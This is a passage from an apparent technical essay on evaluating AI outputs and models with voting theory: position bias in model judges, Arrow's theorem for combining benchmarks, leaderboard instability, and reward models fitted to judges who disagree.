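The weighted loss prevents copies of C from changing the ranking, but C itself can still change it. If we remove C, A ranks first again. With all three answers present, A ranks first whenever C has less than a fifth of the total weight. The weights depend on how we measure distance and what we count as the space of possible answers, so those choices can determine whether A or B ranks first.

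The distance between embeddings is the obvious measure, but it can be small even when one instruction reverses the other, as Frias's tests showed. A weighted loss based on this distance would treat "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" as near-duplicates and split one answer's weight between them. The guarantee would also no longer be useful, because judges' preferences change sharply over that short distance.

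Gul and colleagues argue that nobody can identify duplicates from the physical features of the options. Two buses of different colours are duplicates for a traveller who ignores colour but not for one who cares about it. They therefore define duplicates as options that can replace each other without changing how often people choose anything else. An overseer could similarly look for answers with the same win rates against every other answer. But two very different answers can have the same win rates, so somebody still has to read them to check whether they are duplicates.

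### When added answers should count

An overseer may have good reason to let C affect the ranking. Suppose C is a refusal to answer. The percentages then mean that 40% of judges prefer no answer to A, while only 20% prefer no answer to B. The direct comparison between A and B can't show this difference, which many overseers would want to count against A.

The same percentages would arise if 55% of judges ranked the answers A, B, C, 5% ranked them B, A, C, 20% ranked them B, C, A, and 20% ranked them C, B, A. Then 40% of judges would put A last and none would put B last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda score favours compromise answers over polarizing ones, and that critics say it rewards blandness. An overseer might want a compromise when choosing a reply to a question about grief, but might not when choosing a proof, because if A is the correct proof, the judges who ranked it last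 made a mistake.

C's influence is harder to defend if C is a weak answer from an old model. B's large margin over C might come from a feature the overseer doesn't value, such as length, and the number of similar answers in the pool might depend only on which models someone happened to sample.

Sometimes each copy should count in full. Suppose the pool is a random sample of what a deployed model would say, and the overseer wants to know how often a new answer would improve on it. If the model gives some version of A four times out of six, then versions of A should make up four sixths of the comparisons, and reweighting them would make the estimate wrong. Clone robustness suits an overseer who wants to compare the answers themselves, regardless of how often the model gives them.

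An overseer can make the choice explicit by fixing a panel of opponents in advance, giving each a weight, and scoring every answer by its weighted average win rate against the panel. New answers don't join the panel, so they can't change old scores. The ranking can still contradict a direct comparison, as it would here if C had enough weight in the panel.

### Order of presentation

So far we have taken the percentages as given, but when the judge is a model, they can depend on which answer is shown first. Swapping two answers can't change which is better, so a judge that reverses its preference after a swap must be wrong at least once.

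Such reversals are common. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models judged pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, seeing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they reversed themselves on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open models and found reversal rates of 32% to 50% on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, and 17% to 38% on comparisons from the chat benchmark MT-Bench.

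The favoured position varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of the 908 comparisons that showed an order effect, and the first in both orders only once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second in 68 of 142 such comparisons and the first in 38. GPT-4o-mini also tended to choose the second summary in that paper, and did so again in tests by Zarei and colleagues. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the answer shown first to GPT-4o-mini won a majority on 21 of 29 questions.

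The layout of the prompt may be part of the explanation. Zarei and colleagues placed the article either before or after the two summaries, and in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary both times in 52% of pairs when the article came first, and the second summary both times in 26% when the article came last. A correction that an overseer measures with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

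### What averaging over both orders repairs

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the two verdicts. If the favoured position adds a fixed bonus to an answer's score, averaging removes the advantage because each answer gets the bonus once, and the better answer still wins more than half the time.

But the average understates how much better the stronger answer is. Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer B to C 80% of the time, and the first position adds a bonus of 3. B then wins 99% of the time when it comes first and 17% when it comes second, for an average of 58%. Borda scores depend on the size of each margin, so this can change the ranking. If the judge has this bias only when comparing B with C, B's score in the pool of three falls from 0.625 to 0.51, and A takes the lead with an unchanged 0.575, even though the overseer has averaged over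 both orders for every pair.

Averaging also can't show which answer is better when a judge reverses itself. On such pairs, Shaik and colleagues found that the judge's first verdict matched the answer known to be better only 47% to 51% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% on the other pairs. Averaging turns each reversal into a draw, which reflects the judge's inconsistency better than either verdict alone. Dropping the reversals exaggerates the margins. If X wins both times in 30 pairs out of 100, Y wins both times in 20 and the judge reverses itself on 50, X's win rate is 55% if reversals count as draws and 60% if the overseer drops them.

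Swapping the order of the summaries does not remove other biases, such as a preference for longer summaries. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled for length, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons. Holding each summary to about a tenth of its article's length reduced this to 57%. The judges also disagreed with one another. Even after the results from both orders were combined, Cohen's kappa between pairs of judges was only 0.29 to 0.52.

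Judges' verdicts can also vary at random. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that two judges changed some verdicts when given the same prompt again, despite settings meant to prevent this. The same model still won overall in all ten runs, in either order. One of the two models compared was a smaller version of the other, so position might still have mattered between more evenly matched models. In the tests by Shaik and colleagues, the reversals did come from the order, since repeating 100 prompts changed no verdicts and swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 of them.

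Letting the judge declare a draw can increase disagreement between its verdicts in the two orders. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet with the article first, its disagreement rose from 53% to 70%. The option worked better when the judge also assessed each criterion separately and wrote an analysis before deciding. Adding both the analysis and the option cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without either. The judges then named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and most of the rest were draws in both orders. An overseer who wants a full ranking will need many more comparisons when judges declare so many draws.

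### Checking a ranking

The first check is to add a paraphrase and refit. An overseer can start without any new verdicts by copying an answer's percentages and entering 50% for the copy against the original. It is worth doing this for several answers in turn and recording how many copies of each it takes to change the order of the leading answers. In the example, one copy of A leaves the order unchanged, two produce an exact tie, and three put A ahead. The overseer should then have judges compare a real paraphrase with the original. If either wins much more than half the time, the judges are responding to wording, and the two answers are not clones for these judges.

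The second check is to leave out each answer outside the top two, one at a time, and refit. If removing C reverses the order of A and B, the overseer should read all three and decide whether the standard C sets should count. When the comparisons include loops, the overseer can use the product rule to spot a possible reversal before refitting. If the two products are nearly equal for every set of three answers, removing an answer is unlikely to reverse a clear lead.

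The third check is to swap positions. The overseer should judge a sample of pairs in both orders and repeat some in the same order. Reversals are evidence of position bias only if they are more frequent when the order is swapped than when it is repeated. The overseer should calculate the reversal rate separately for each pair of models or type of answer, because uneven bias can change the ranking even after averaging. The overseer can also fit one ranking to the verdicts from the first order and another to those from the second. If the two rankings have different leaders, the averaged ranking should not decide which answer to train on.

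## Combining many tests into one ranking of models

An overseer choosing between models usually has results from many tests, such as coding problems, exam questions and attempts to extract dangerous advice. The tests rarely rank the models in the same order. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) proposed combining benchmark results by treating each test as a voter whose ballot lists the models from best to worst. Voting theory then shows what a rule for combining the ballots can and cannot do.

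### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least two tests and at least three models, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- Ordering: the result is a complete ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- Unanimity: if every test puts A above B, so does the combined ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined order of A and B depends only on how each test orders A and B.
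- No dictator: no single test always gets its way whenever it puts one model above another.

Luce's axiom has the same name but is a claim about one judge. It requires the judge's odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever other options are offered, so data about the judge can refute it. Arrow's axiom constrains the overseer's rule for combining tests and does not involve odds. Under Arrow's axiom, the combined order of A and B must stay the same if a new model is added, and also if C, already on the leaderboard, drops from first to last on some test.

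To see why the conditions collide, call a group of tests decisive if the combined ranking puts one model above another whenever every test in the group does, whatever the remaining tests show. Suppose that tests 1 and 2 together are decisive, and that the rankings are:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | A | B | C |
| Test 2 | B | C | A |
| Test 3 | C | A | B |

Tests 1 and 2 both rank B above C, so the combined ranking does too. If the combined ranking places A above B or level with it, then it also places A above C, although only test 1 has them in that order. If it places A below B, only test 2 has them in that order. Either way, the combined ranking follows one test against the other two on some pair of models.

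A test that can overrule the others on one pair can do so on every pair. Suppose test 1 overrules the others on A and C. If test 1 ranks the models A, C, B and the other tests all put C first, then in the combined ranking A is still above C by independence, and C is above B by unanimity. A is therefore above B, however the other tests order those two. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so test 1 is a dictator. With more tests, each row of the table stands for a group. We start with all the tests, which are decisive by unanimity, and keep splitting the decisive group until only one test is left.

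Majority voting on each pair avoids a dictator, but here it produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tests to one. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in HELM, Stanford's suite of language-model evaluations. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

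### When the tests mostly agree

Gordienko and colleagues would give up universal domain, because real tests don't produce every combination of rankings. One helpful pattern is single-peakedness, which means we can arrange the models in a line so that each test ranks one model highest and ranks the models on each side of it lower the further away they are. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting then meets all of Arrow's other conditions if the number of tests is odd.

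For example, on questions about human ageing, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and another version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The version with the shortest answers was second on both accuracy and speed, so it belongs in the middle of the line. It beat each of the other two models on two of the three measures.

Across 198,702 combinations of models, measures and exam subjects, majority voting gave a ranking without cycles 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. But many of these combinations included several near-identical versions of accuracy. With two versions of accuracy and one measure of efficiency, cycles almost never appeared, because the two similar measures nearly always agreed and so formed a majority. With one measure each of accuracy, speed and brevity, majority voting avoided cycles 81% of the time. An overseer who combines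 capability tests with safety tests should expect a rate closer to 81% than to 94%.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of benchmarks for AI agents, also found evidence that tests overlap. A single underlying factor explained 67% of the variation in benchmark scores but only 32% of the variation on individual tasks, so averaging within each benchmark had already hidden much of the disagreement among tasks.

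If majority voting produces a cycle, the overseer may still be able to choose a model. Gordienko and colleagues obtained a full ranking for 40 of 80 datasets from the OpenML collection. For another 21, one model beat every other despite a cycle among the lower-ranked models. For 18 of the remaining 19, they could narrow the choice to a smaller group whose members all beat every model outside it.

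### Averaging the scores

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the order of the models on each test. Averaging numerical scores also uses the size of each gap, so the theorem does not apply to it. The order of two averages depends only on those two models' scores, so a third model cannot change it. But the overseer has to accept that a point on one test is worth the same as a point on any other.

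Suppose one test has multiple-choice questions with four options, so that guessing earns 25%, and the other has open-ended questions, on which guessing earns nothing. We can rescale the first test so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect paper scores 100:

| | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Average | Multiple choice, rescaled | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 61.7 |
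| Model B | 70 | 61 | 65.5 | 60.0 | 60.5 |

The new zero point does not affect the order, because it lowers both models' scores by the same amount. The order reverses because the new unit turns A's 10-point lead on multiple choice into 13.3 points, more than B's 11-point lead on the open-ended test. A ranks first whenever a raw point on multiple choice is worth more than 1.1 points on the open-ended test. An overseer who cannot say whether it is worth that much has no basis for ranking the two models by their averages.

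Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* announced this kind of rescaling for the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In its example, one model scores 0 on an open-ended test and 52 on a test with two options per question, while another scores 10 and 40, so their raw averages are 26 and 25. Guessing earns 50 on the two-option test, so Hugging Face treats both models' scores on it as roughly zero after rescaling, and the second model moves ahead. That change in order depends on how the leaderboard handles scores below chance. If they count as zero, the 52 becomes 4, the 40 becomes 0, and the new averages are 2 and 5. If they count as negative, the 40 becomes −20, the averages are 2 and −5, and the first model stays ahead.

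Some methods of rescaling let other models affect the result again. Suppose A, B and C score 90, 80 and 70 on coding and 60, 70 and 65 on safety, and the overseer rescales each test so that the lowest score is 0 and the highest is 1. A averages 0.50 and B averages 0.75. Then model D joins, with 75 on coding and 0 on safety. The range of safety scores grows from 10 points to 70, so B's advantage on safety shrinks from 1 to 0.14, and A now leads 0.93 to 0.75. Adding one very unsafe model made safety count for less in comparing A and B. Rescaling between fixed reference points, such as the score expected from guessing and a perfect score, avoids this.

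### Diversity and sensitivity

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how easily irrelevant changes disturb real rankings. They studied seven suites that average scores, including GLUE, MMLU and the first Open LLM Leaderboard. They also studied eleven that rank models by win rate, including three from HELM and seven from HEIM, which evaluates image generators. Their measure of diversity is 0 if every test ranks the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. Sensitivity is the most that an irrelevant change can alter the overall ranking.

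For suites that average scores, the irrelevant change was to replace some of a test's correct answers with random ones. If half the answers remain intact, every gap between models shrinks by half, so the test ranks the models in the same order but has less influence on the average. Zhang and Hardt searched for the mix of correct and random answers that changed the overall ranking most, leaving as few as 1% of a test's answers intact, or sometimes fewer.

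| | Diversity | Share of model pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% |

The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96. This is partly arithmetic, since no reweighting can reverse the order of two models that every test ranks the same way. These results are also worst cases, and the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13% when at least half of the answers had to stay intact.

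For suites based on win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and looked for weaker models whose addition would reorder them most. The correlation with diversity was lower, at 0.61. In more than half of the suites, some leading model moved by at least half the length of that top group. This can be a small move, because the HEIM suites had only 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models and half of that was two places.

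An overseer should not respond by removing tests that rank the models differently. One test copied a hundred times would give a perfectly stable ranking, but it would not measure what the other tests measured. If one model scores higher on coding tests and another on safety tests, a ranking that changes with the tests' weights reflects a real choice between coding and safety. *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, computes both measures, so an overseer can check how fragile a ranking is before publishing it.

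Later work found similar instability without such extreme changes. Gordienko and colleagues averaged 15 models' ranks on accuracy, speed and brevity for questions on world history. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. They found such reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

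Removing a model can be just as disruptive. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports the effect of deleting the most influential model from a set of 57,477 human votes on 64 models in Chatbot Arena. Twenty-eight other models changed rank, by up to 10 places. The deletion also removed 6.2% of the votes, so some of the movement may come from having less data. On MT-Bench, deleting a model changed no ranks, although it removed 30% of the votes.

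### What each voting method gives up

Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tests. Four rank the models A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. If each model is scored by its number of wins over other models, A and B tie with 10 each, and C has 7. Suppose model D is then added and finishes immediately behind B on every test, as a slightly weaker version of B might. B then has 19 wins and A has 16 (the paper misprints this as 17). A developer could therefore move B ahead of A by also submitting a worse copy of B.

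Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, compare voting methods by three properties that matter when tests are the voters:

- Condorcet consistency: a model that beats every other model on a majority of tests comes first.
- Clone consistency: adding near-duplicates of a model does not change the ranking.
- Population consistency: if two separate sets of tests have the same winner, that model also wins on all the tests together.

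No method that always names a definite winner can have both Condorcet consistency and population consistency. The table applies several methods to the nine tests before D joins:

| Method | Result | What the overseer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | A ranking without cycles |
| Win rate (Borda score) | A and B tie, then C | Independence, Condorcet and clone consistency |
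| Kemeny–Young | A, B, C | Independence, clone and population consistency |
| Ranked pairs or Schulze | A, B, C | Independence and population consistency |
| Maximal lotteries | A with chance 5/9, C with 3/9, B with 1/9 | A definite ranking |

Kemeny–Young uses Kemeny's distance (see the section on agreement) to pick the ranking that reverses the fewest pairs across the tests' rankings. It keeps A ahead of B when D is added, but it still violates Arrow's independence axiom. In the original example it ranks A above C, yet removing B reverses their order because C beats A on five of the nine tests.

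This method also has a characterization theorem. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the only rule with Condorcet consistency, relabelling symmetry between candidates, and consistency. Consistency here means that if two sets of tests produce the same full ranking, the combined set must produce it too. If the two sets agree on the winner but rank the other models differently, the combined set can have a different winner, so the theorem is compatible with the table.

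Finding the Kemeny–Young ranking can require searching a huge number of possible orders, about 21 trillion for 16 models. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) instead gives each model a numerical rating and adjusts the ratings to reduce a smooth approximation of the number of reversed pairs. On 865 sets of rankings, the tested versions of this method differed from the exact answer on at most 4.3% of pairs on average.

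A maximal lottery gives each model a probability, chosen so that no other lottery would beat it in a majority comparison. It has all three properties that Lanctot and colleagues list, and adding D doesn't change the probabilities. But few overseers would choose a model for release by drawing lots. Lanctot and colleagues instead group the models with positive probability, remove them, and repeat the calculation for the rest. In the example, A, B and C are all in the first group, which correctly shows that the tests conflict, but the overseer still has to choose among them.

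Clone consistency applies only to copies of models. If someone adds a second coding test, coding gets a second vote under all these methods. Lanctot and colleagues let the evaluator choose how to weight the tests. Developers can also train on the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) measures how hard a leaderboard is to rig by the smallest number of tests a developer would have to train on to move a given model to first place.

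A shortlist may need a different rule. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) considers users who will try the top k models, and requires that no more than 1/k of them prefer any one excluded model to every model on the list. Suppose 60% of tests rank six models from A to F and 40% rank them in the opposite order. Majority voting puts A, B and C in the top three, but 40% of the tests rank F above all of them, which exceeds the limit of one third. If those 40% are the safety tests, the overseer should probably examine F too.

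### When a pass mark is enough

Many decisions don't require a ranking. An overseer who only needs to know which models are acceptable can set a pass mark on every test and approve the models that reach all of them. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because this procedure doesn't rank the models against each other. In the earlier example with four models, if the pass mark is 65 on both coding and safety, B and C are approved and A and D are rejected. Adding or removing D doesn't change the results for the other three, and the overseer doesn't have to decide how many points on coding are worth a point on safety.

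This works only if the pass marks are fixed. If the pass mark for each test is instead the average score, D's safety score of 0 lowers the safety average from 65 to 49, and A passes on safety without having improved.

If several models pass and the overseer can release only one, the overseer can choose between them using a single test, such as coding, where B would win. To rank all the models, we can put those that pass above those that fail and order each group by coding score. This ranking has no cycles, and the order of any two models doesn't depend on the others. It also respects unanimity, because a model that beats another on every test has a higher coding score and passes whenever the other does. Coding is not a dictator, since A has the best coding score but ranks below B and C.

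This is possible because the rule uses whether each score reaches the pass mark, as well as the order of the models on each test. The overseer therefore has to be able to justify the marks. A model that scores 64 on safety ranks below one that scores 65, however much better it is at coding, and measurement error alone could easily account for a one-point gap. The overseer can check whether such errors affect the result by moving each mark up and down by the test's margin of error and seeing which approvals change. If a model's approval changes, it needs more testing before release.

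## Fitting one reward to judges who disagree

Judges can compare only a limited number of answers, but training a language model requires a score for every answer it might write. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which computes a score from features of the answer, and train the language model to write answers that score highly. The features are usually an embedding. In the simplest case the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the features.

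Requiring the reward to be linear limits which rankings it can produce. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three answers with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, but not in the other four orders.

When each answer's score can be set independently, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda score, so it satisfies unanimity. If every judge ranks X above Y, then X does at least as well as Y against every other answer and beats Y directly, so X has the higher Borda score. This argument fails when the scores must come from a restricted family of functions.

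### How a fit can overrule every judge

Suppose that two thirds of the judges care only about helpfulness and one third only about safety. They compare four answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Fitted reward, with C set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0.84 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.32 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| C′ | 2.1 | 9 | −0.03 |

Every judge prefers C′ to C, because it is both more helpful and safer. But if we fit a linear Bradley–Terry reward to all six comparisons, we get approximately

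0.095 × helpfulness − 0.044 × safety,

which ranks C above C′. No judge dislikes safety, yet the reward penalizes it.

The negative weight comes from the other five comparisons. In each of them, two thirds of the judges prefer the more helpful and less safe answer, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. B is only 1 point more helpful than C, while A is 6 points more helpful than C, so a reward based on helpfulness alone would make A's lead over C six times B's. B is also 5 points less safe than C, so a negative weight on safety brings the two leads closer together. The comparison between C′ and C raises the weight, but not enough to make it positive.

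The reward also violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward to match the majority on every pair whenever some reward in the family can. In this case, a reward based on helpfulness alone would do so. An overseer who knew what each feature meant could forbid negative weights, but the features in an embedding rarely have clear meanings.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that for every loss in a broad class, there are answers and judges for which the fitted linear reward violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, even if every judge ranks every answer. For each judge and pair of answers, let z be the reward of the answer the judge rejected minus the reward of the one the judge preferred. The fit minimizes the sum of a loss ℓ(z) over all judges and pairs. The theorem covers every ℓ that is either strictly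 convex or both convex and nondecreasing, provided that ℓ(z) < ℓ(0) for some z. This includes the Bradley–Terry loss, ln(1 + eᶻ).

The construction starts with three answers whose features are a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A majority ranks them a, b, c, and everyone else ranks them in reverse. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the reward gap between a and b must equal the gap between b and c, by symmetry. The first gap is the weight on the first feature, and the second gap is the sum of both weights, so the second weight must be zero.

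Each answer then gets a near-copy. The copies a′ and b′ are lower by a tiny amount ε on the first feature. The copy c′ is also lower by ε on the first feature, but higher by δε on the second, where δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The majority cares enough about the second feature to prefer c′ to c, and the minority prefers c′ because it dislikes the first feature. (The paper gives the majority weights of (1, 1), which would make it prefer c. Weights of (1, K) with K above 1/δ correct this.)

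The copies do not change the best fit when ε is zero and change it only slightly when ε is small. The weight on the first feature therefore stays positive and the weight on the second stays close to zero, so c′ gets a lower reward than c. For other losses the second weight may not be close to zero, but δ in the proof is small enough to make that weight's effect negligible.

### More flexible rewards

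In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) ask whether a more flexible reward would solve the problem. They treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the judges. They prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided parameter size in the networks is suitably limited. Two features and three judges are enough to produce the failure in both cases. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers.

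These theorems start with a fixed family of rewards and construct answers on which it fails. For polynomials of degree d, the proof uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. If the set of answers is fixed instead, a flexible enough reward can score each answer independently of the others, and the Bradley–Terry fit then respects unanimity on that set. So a larger reward model may well reduce the number of violations, but no fixed size prevents them on every dataset.

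### Changing the data

Hollender and Kraiczy also looked for a fix that changes the comparisons but keeps the loss. Each comparison has a direction and a length in the space of features. In the example, B scores 1 point higher than C on helpfulness and 5 points lower on safety. Longer differences and more common directions have more influence on the fit. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a linear reward satisfies unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and have equal length, at least two judges have different priorities, and the loss meets mild conditions. Covering all directions uniformly is not enough on its own.

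The proof uses symmetry. When the data look the same from every direction, a judge's total loss depends only on the overall size of the reward's weights and the angle between those weights and the judge's own. Suppose every judge prefers some change to an answer but the reward penalizes it. Tilting the reward's weights towards that change, without altering their size, reduces the angle between them and every judge's weights. This lowers every judge's loss, so the original weights were not the best fit.

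Rescaling every difference to length 1 before fitting is easy, and in the example it is enough to put C′ above C, with weights of about 1.4 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety. But C and C′ also rank above B, although two thirds of the judges prefer B to both. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfectly uniform data. They doubt that this consistency is desirable with such data, because the reward would have to switch completely from one group's priorities to the other's when the groups' shares of the votes crossed 50%.

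Covering directions uniformly is much harder than achieving equal length. Real answers tend to differ in a few common ways, so an overseer would have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones.

### Changing the fit

Ge and colleagues replaced the loss with a voting rule that scores each answer by how many others it beats by majority. The rule gives first place to the highest-scoring answer that some linear reward could put first, then fills each later place in the same way. At every step, it considers only rewards that respect every unanimous preference. The rule needs this condition because they proved that no linear rule using only the direction of each majority can guarantee respect for unanimous preferences.

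Their rule satisfies both axioms but assumes that each judge's ranking comes from a linear reward. Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption by adding a separate correction to each answer's linear reward. They use a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently, to find the smallest total correction that puts every unanimous pair and every majority pair in the right order. If the majorities form a cycle, the method ignores some majority pairs but never a unanimous one.

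The corrections exist only for answers in the data, so the linear part alone is used to score new answers. A second version of the program therefore also penalizes the linear part whenever it fails to order a pair correctly by at least a small margin.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for group deliberation. In each of 2,710 small elections, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 elections and embeddings with 768 features. The table shows the average share of pairs that each linear reward put in the wrong order:

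| | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.2% | 22.7% | 17.5% |
| Smallest correction | 0.7% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Smallest correction, with penalty | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

With free scores, the Bradley–Terry figure for unanimous pairs would have been zero, so the restriction to linear rewards causes violations on real data. The improvement is less certain. Each trial had at most 3,000 pairs and 768 adjustable weights, and the violations were counted on the same pairs that the programs had fitted, so the counts do not show how well the rewards would rank new statements. The counts also treat a three-to-two majority the same as a four-to-one majority, whereas Bradley–Terry fits the percentages.

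### Counting violations

If an axiom must hold in every case, a reward that reverses one unanimous pair in a million fails it just as a reward that reverses half of them does. Bachmann and colleagues propose counting violations instead, and they describe two ways to do so for unanimity. An evaluator can sample alternative outputs and count how often every stakeholder prefers the alternative to the system's output. This misses violations if the sample leaves out the better alternatives. The evaluator can also compare the system's output with what it would have produced without the stakeholders' preferences. If everyone prefers the second output, collecting their preferences made the result worse.

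Reversals are easier to count for a reward model, because the overseer can collect pairs on which the judges agree, hold some out of the fit, and count reversals in both the fitted and held-out pairs. Complete agreement is rare with many judges, so a threshold such as 95% is more practical. To test whether the restricted family causes the reversals, the overseer can refit the same comparisons with free scores and see whether they disappear.

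A reward with a low rate of reversals can still have a serious fault. In the example, the reward contradicts the majority on only one pair in six, but its negative weight on safety affects the score of every answer the model might write. Training also pushes the model toward answers with unusually high rewards, which may be very different from those in the original data. The overseer should therefore repeat the count on answers from the trained model and give more weight to reversals that would cause more harm.

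### Cycles and lotteries

Even free scores cannot represent a cycle, because numbers can always be put in a consistent order. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) discuss three judges who disagree in the same pattern as the three tests in the proof of Arrow's theorem, so their majorities form a cycle. The three answers they judge have the same Borda score, but chance variation in training would probably give one a slightly higher reward, and the model would then favour it for no good reason. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that producing each answer a third of the time would better reflect the judges' views.

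That distribution is the maximal lottery from the previous section, which no other lottery beats on average. If the margin is the share of judges who prefer one answer minus the share who prefer the other, each answer's probability in a three-answer cycle is proportional to the margin between the other two:

| Majority | Margin | Probability in the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 60% to 40% | 0.2 | C: 2/9 |
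| B beats C, 65% to 35% | 0.3 | A: 3/9 |
| C beats A, 70% to 30% | 0.4 | B: 4/9 |

We can check this against A. The lottery picks B with probability 4/9, and B loses to A by 0.2. It picks C with probability 2/9, and C beats A by 0.4. The expected loss and gain cancel, and the same happens against B and C. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the same percentages would tie B with C and put A last.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery. Developers first fit a preference model, which predicts how often people prefer one answer to another. They then train the language model, usually by making it compete with versions of itself, so that no other model's answers would beat its own more than half the time. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that pairwise predictions can preserve cycles, which a single reward cannot. Developers also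 penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point, so the result only approximates the maximal lottery.

Halpern and colleagues point out that approximate clones of an answer can affect the lottery, however close they are to the original, although exact copies do not. Suppose 50.1% of judges prefer A to B, so the lottery always picks A. Now add a paraphrase of B that wins 50.1% of comparisons with both A and B. The lottery now always picks the paraphrase, although hardly any judge has a different opinion of the two versions. An overseer who uses Nash learning should therefore look for near-ties before treating the result as the judges' choice.

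### Lost intensity

A comparison shows which answer a judge prefers but not how much it matters to them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure what this can cost. They assume that each answer x has a utility u(x) between 0 and 1 for each judge, and that the judge prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A larger β means that judges pick the answer with the higher utility more reliably. The distortion of a method is

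(highest achievable average utility) / (average utility the method achieves),

in the worst case over all possible groups of judges. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of the achievable utility.

If each judge makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. Bradley–Terry with free scores has a distortion of at most the square of the bound, and for large β its worst case is at least about β:

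| β | Chance of preferring utility 1 to utility 0 | Best possible guarantee, achieved by Nash learning | Upper limit for Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

An example with β = 5 shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose answer X has utility 1 for 20% of the judges and 0 for the rest. Every other answer has utility 0 for the 20% and 0.1 for the rest. The 20% almost always vote for X, and the others vote against it only 62% of the time because their preference is weak. Every comparison therefore comes out close to 50–50. X has an average utility of 0.20 and the other answers have 0.08, but the percentages don't identify X, so a method that relies on them has to guess and will almost always miss X if there are many answers.

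The guarantee for Nash learning has a short proof. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is L = 1/4. Its average slope between 0 and β, divided by L, is less than 1, and we call the average slope ℓ. Gölz and colleagues use straight lines with these slopes to show that

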